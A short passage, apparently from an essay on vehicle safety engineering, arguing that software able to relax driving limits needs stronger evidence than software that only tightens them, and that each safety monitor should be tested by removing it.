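The reply is convincing when the additional software can only make a vehicle more cautious and the extra caution is harmless. It is weaker when the software can also relax a limit, for instance by shortening the following distance on a road it classifies as safe. If the software is wrong, only the last layer can prevent a crash, and it has less room to do so. Engineers should therefore require stronger evidence for software that can relax limits than for software that can only tighten them. They should also test the vehicle with each monitor removed, since a monitor that makes no measurable difference to safety may not be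 worth its false alarms.
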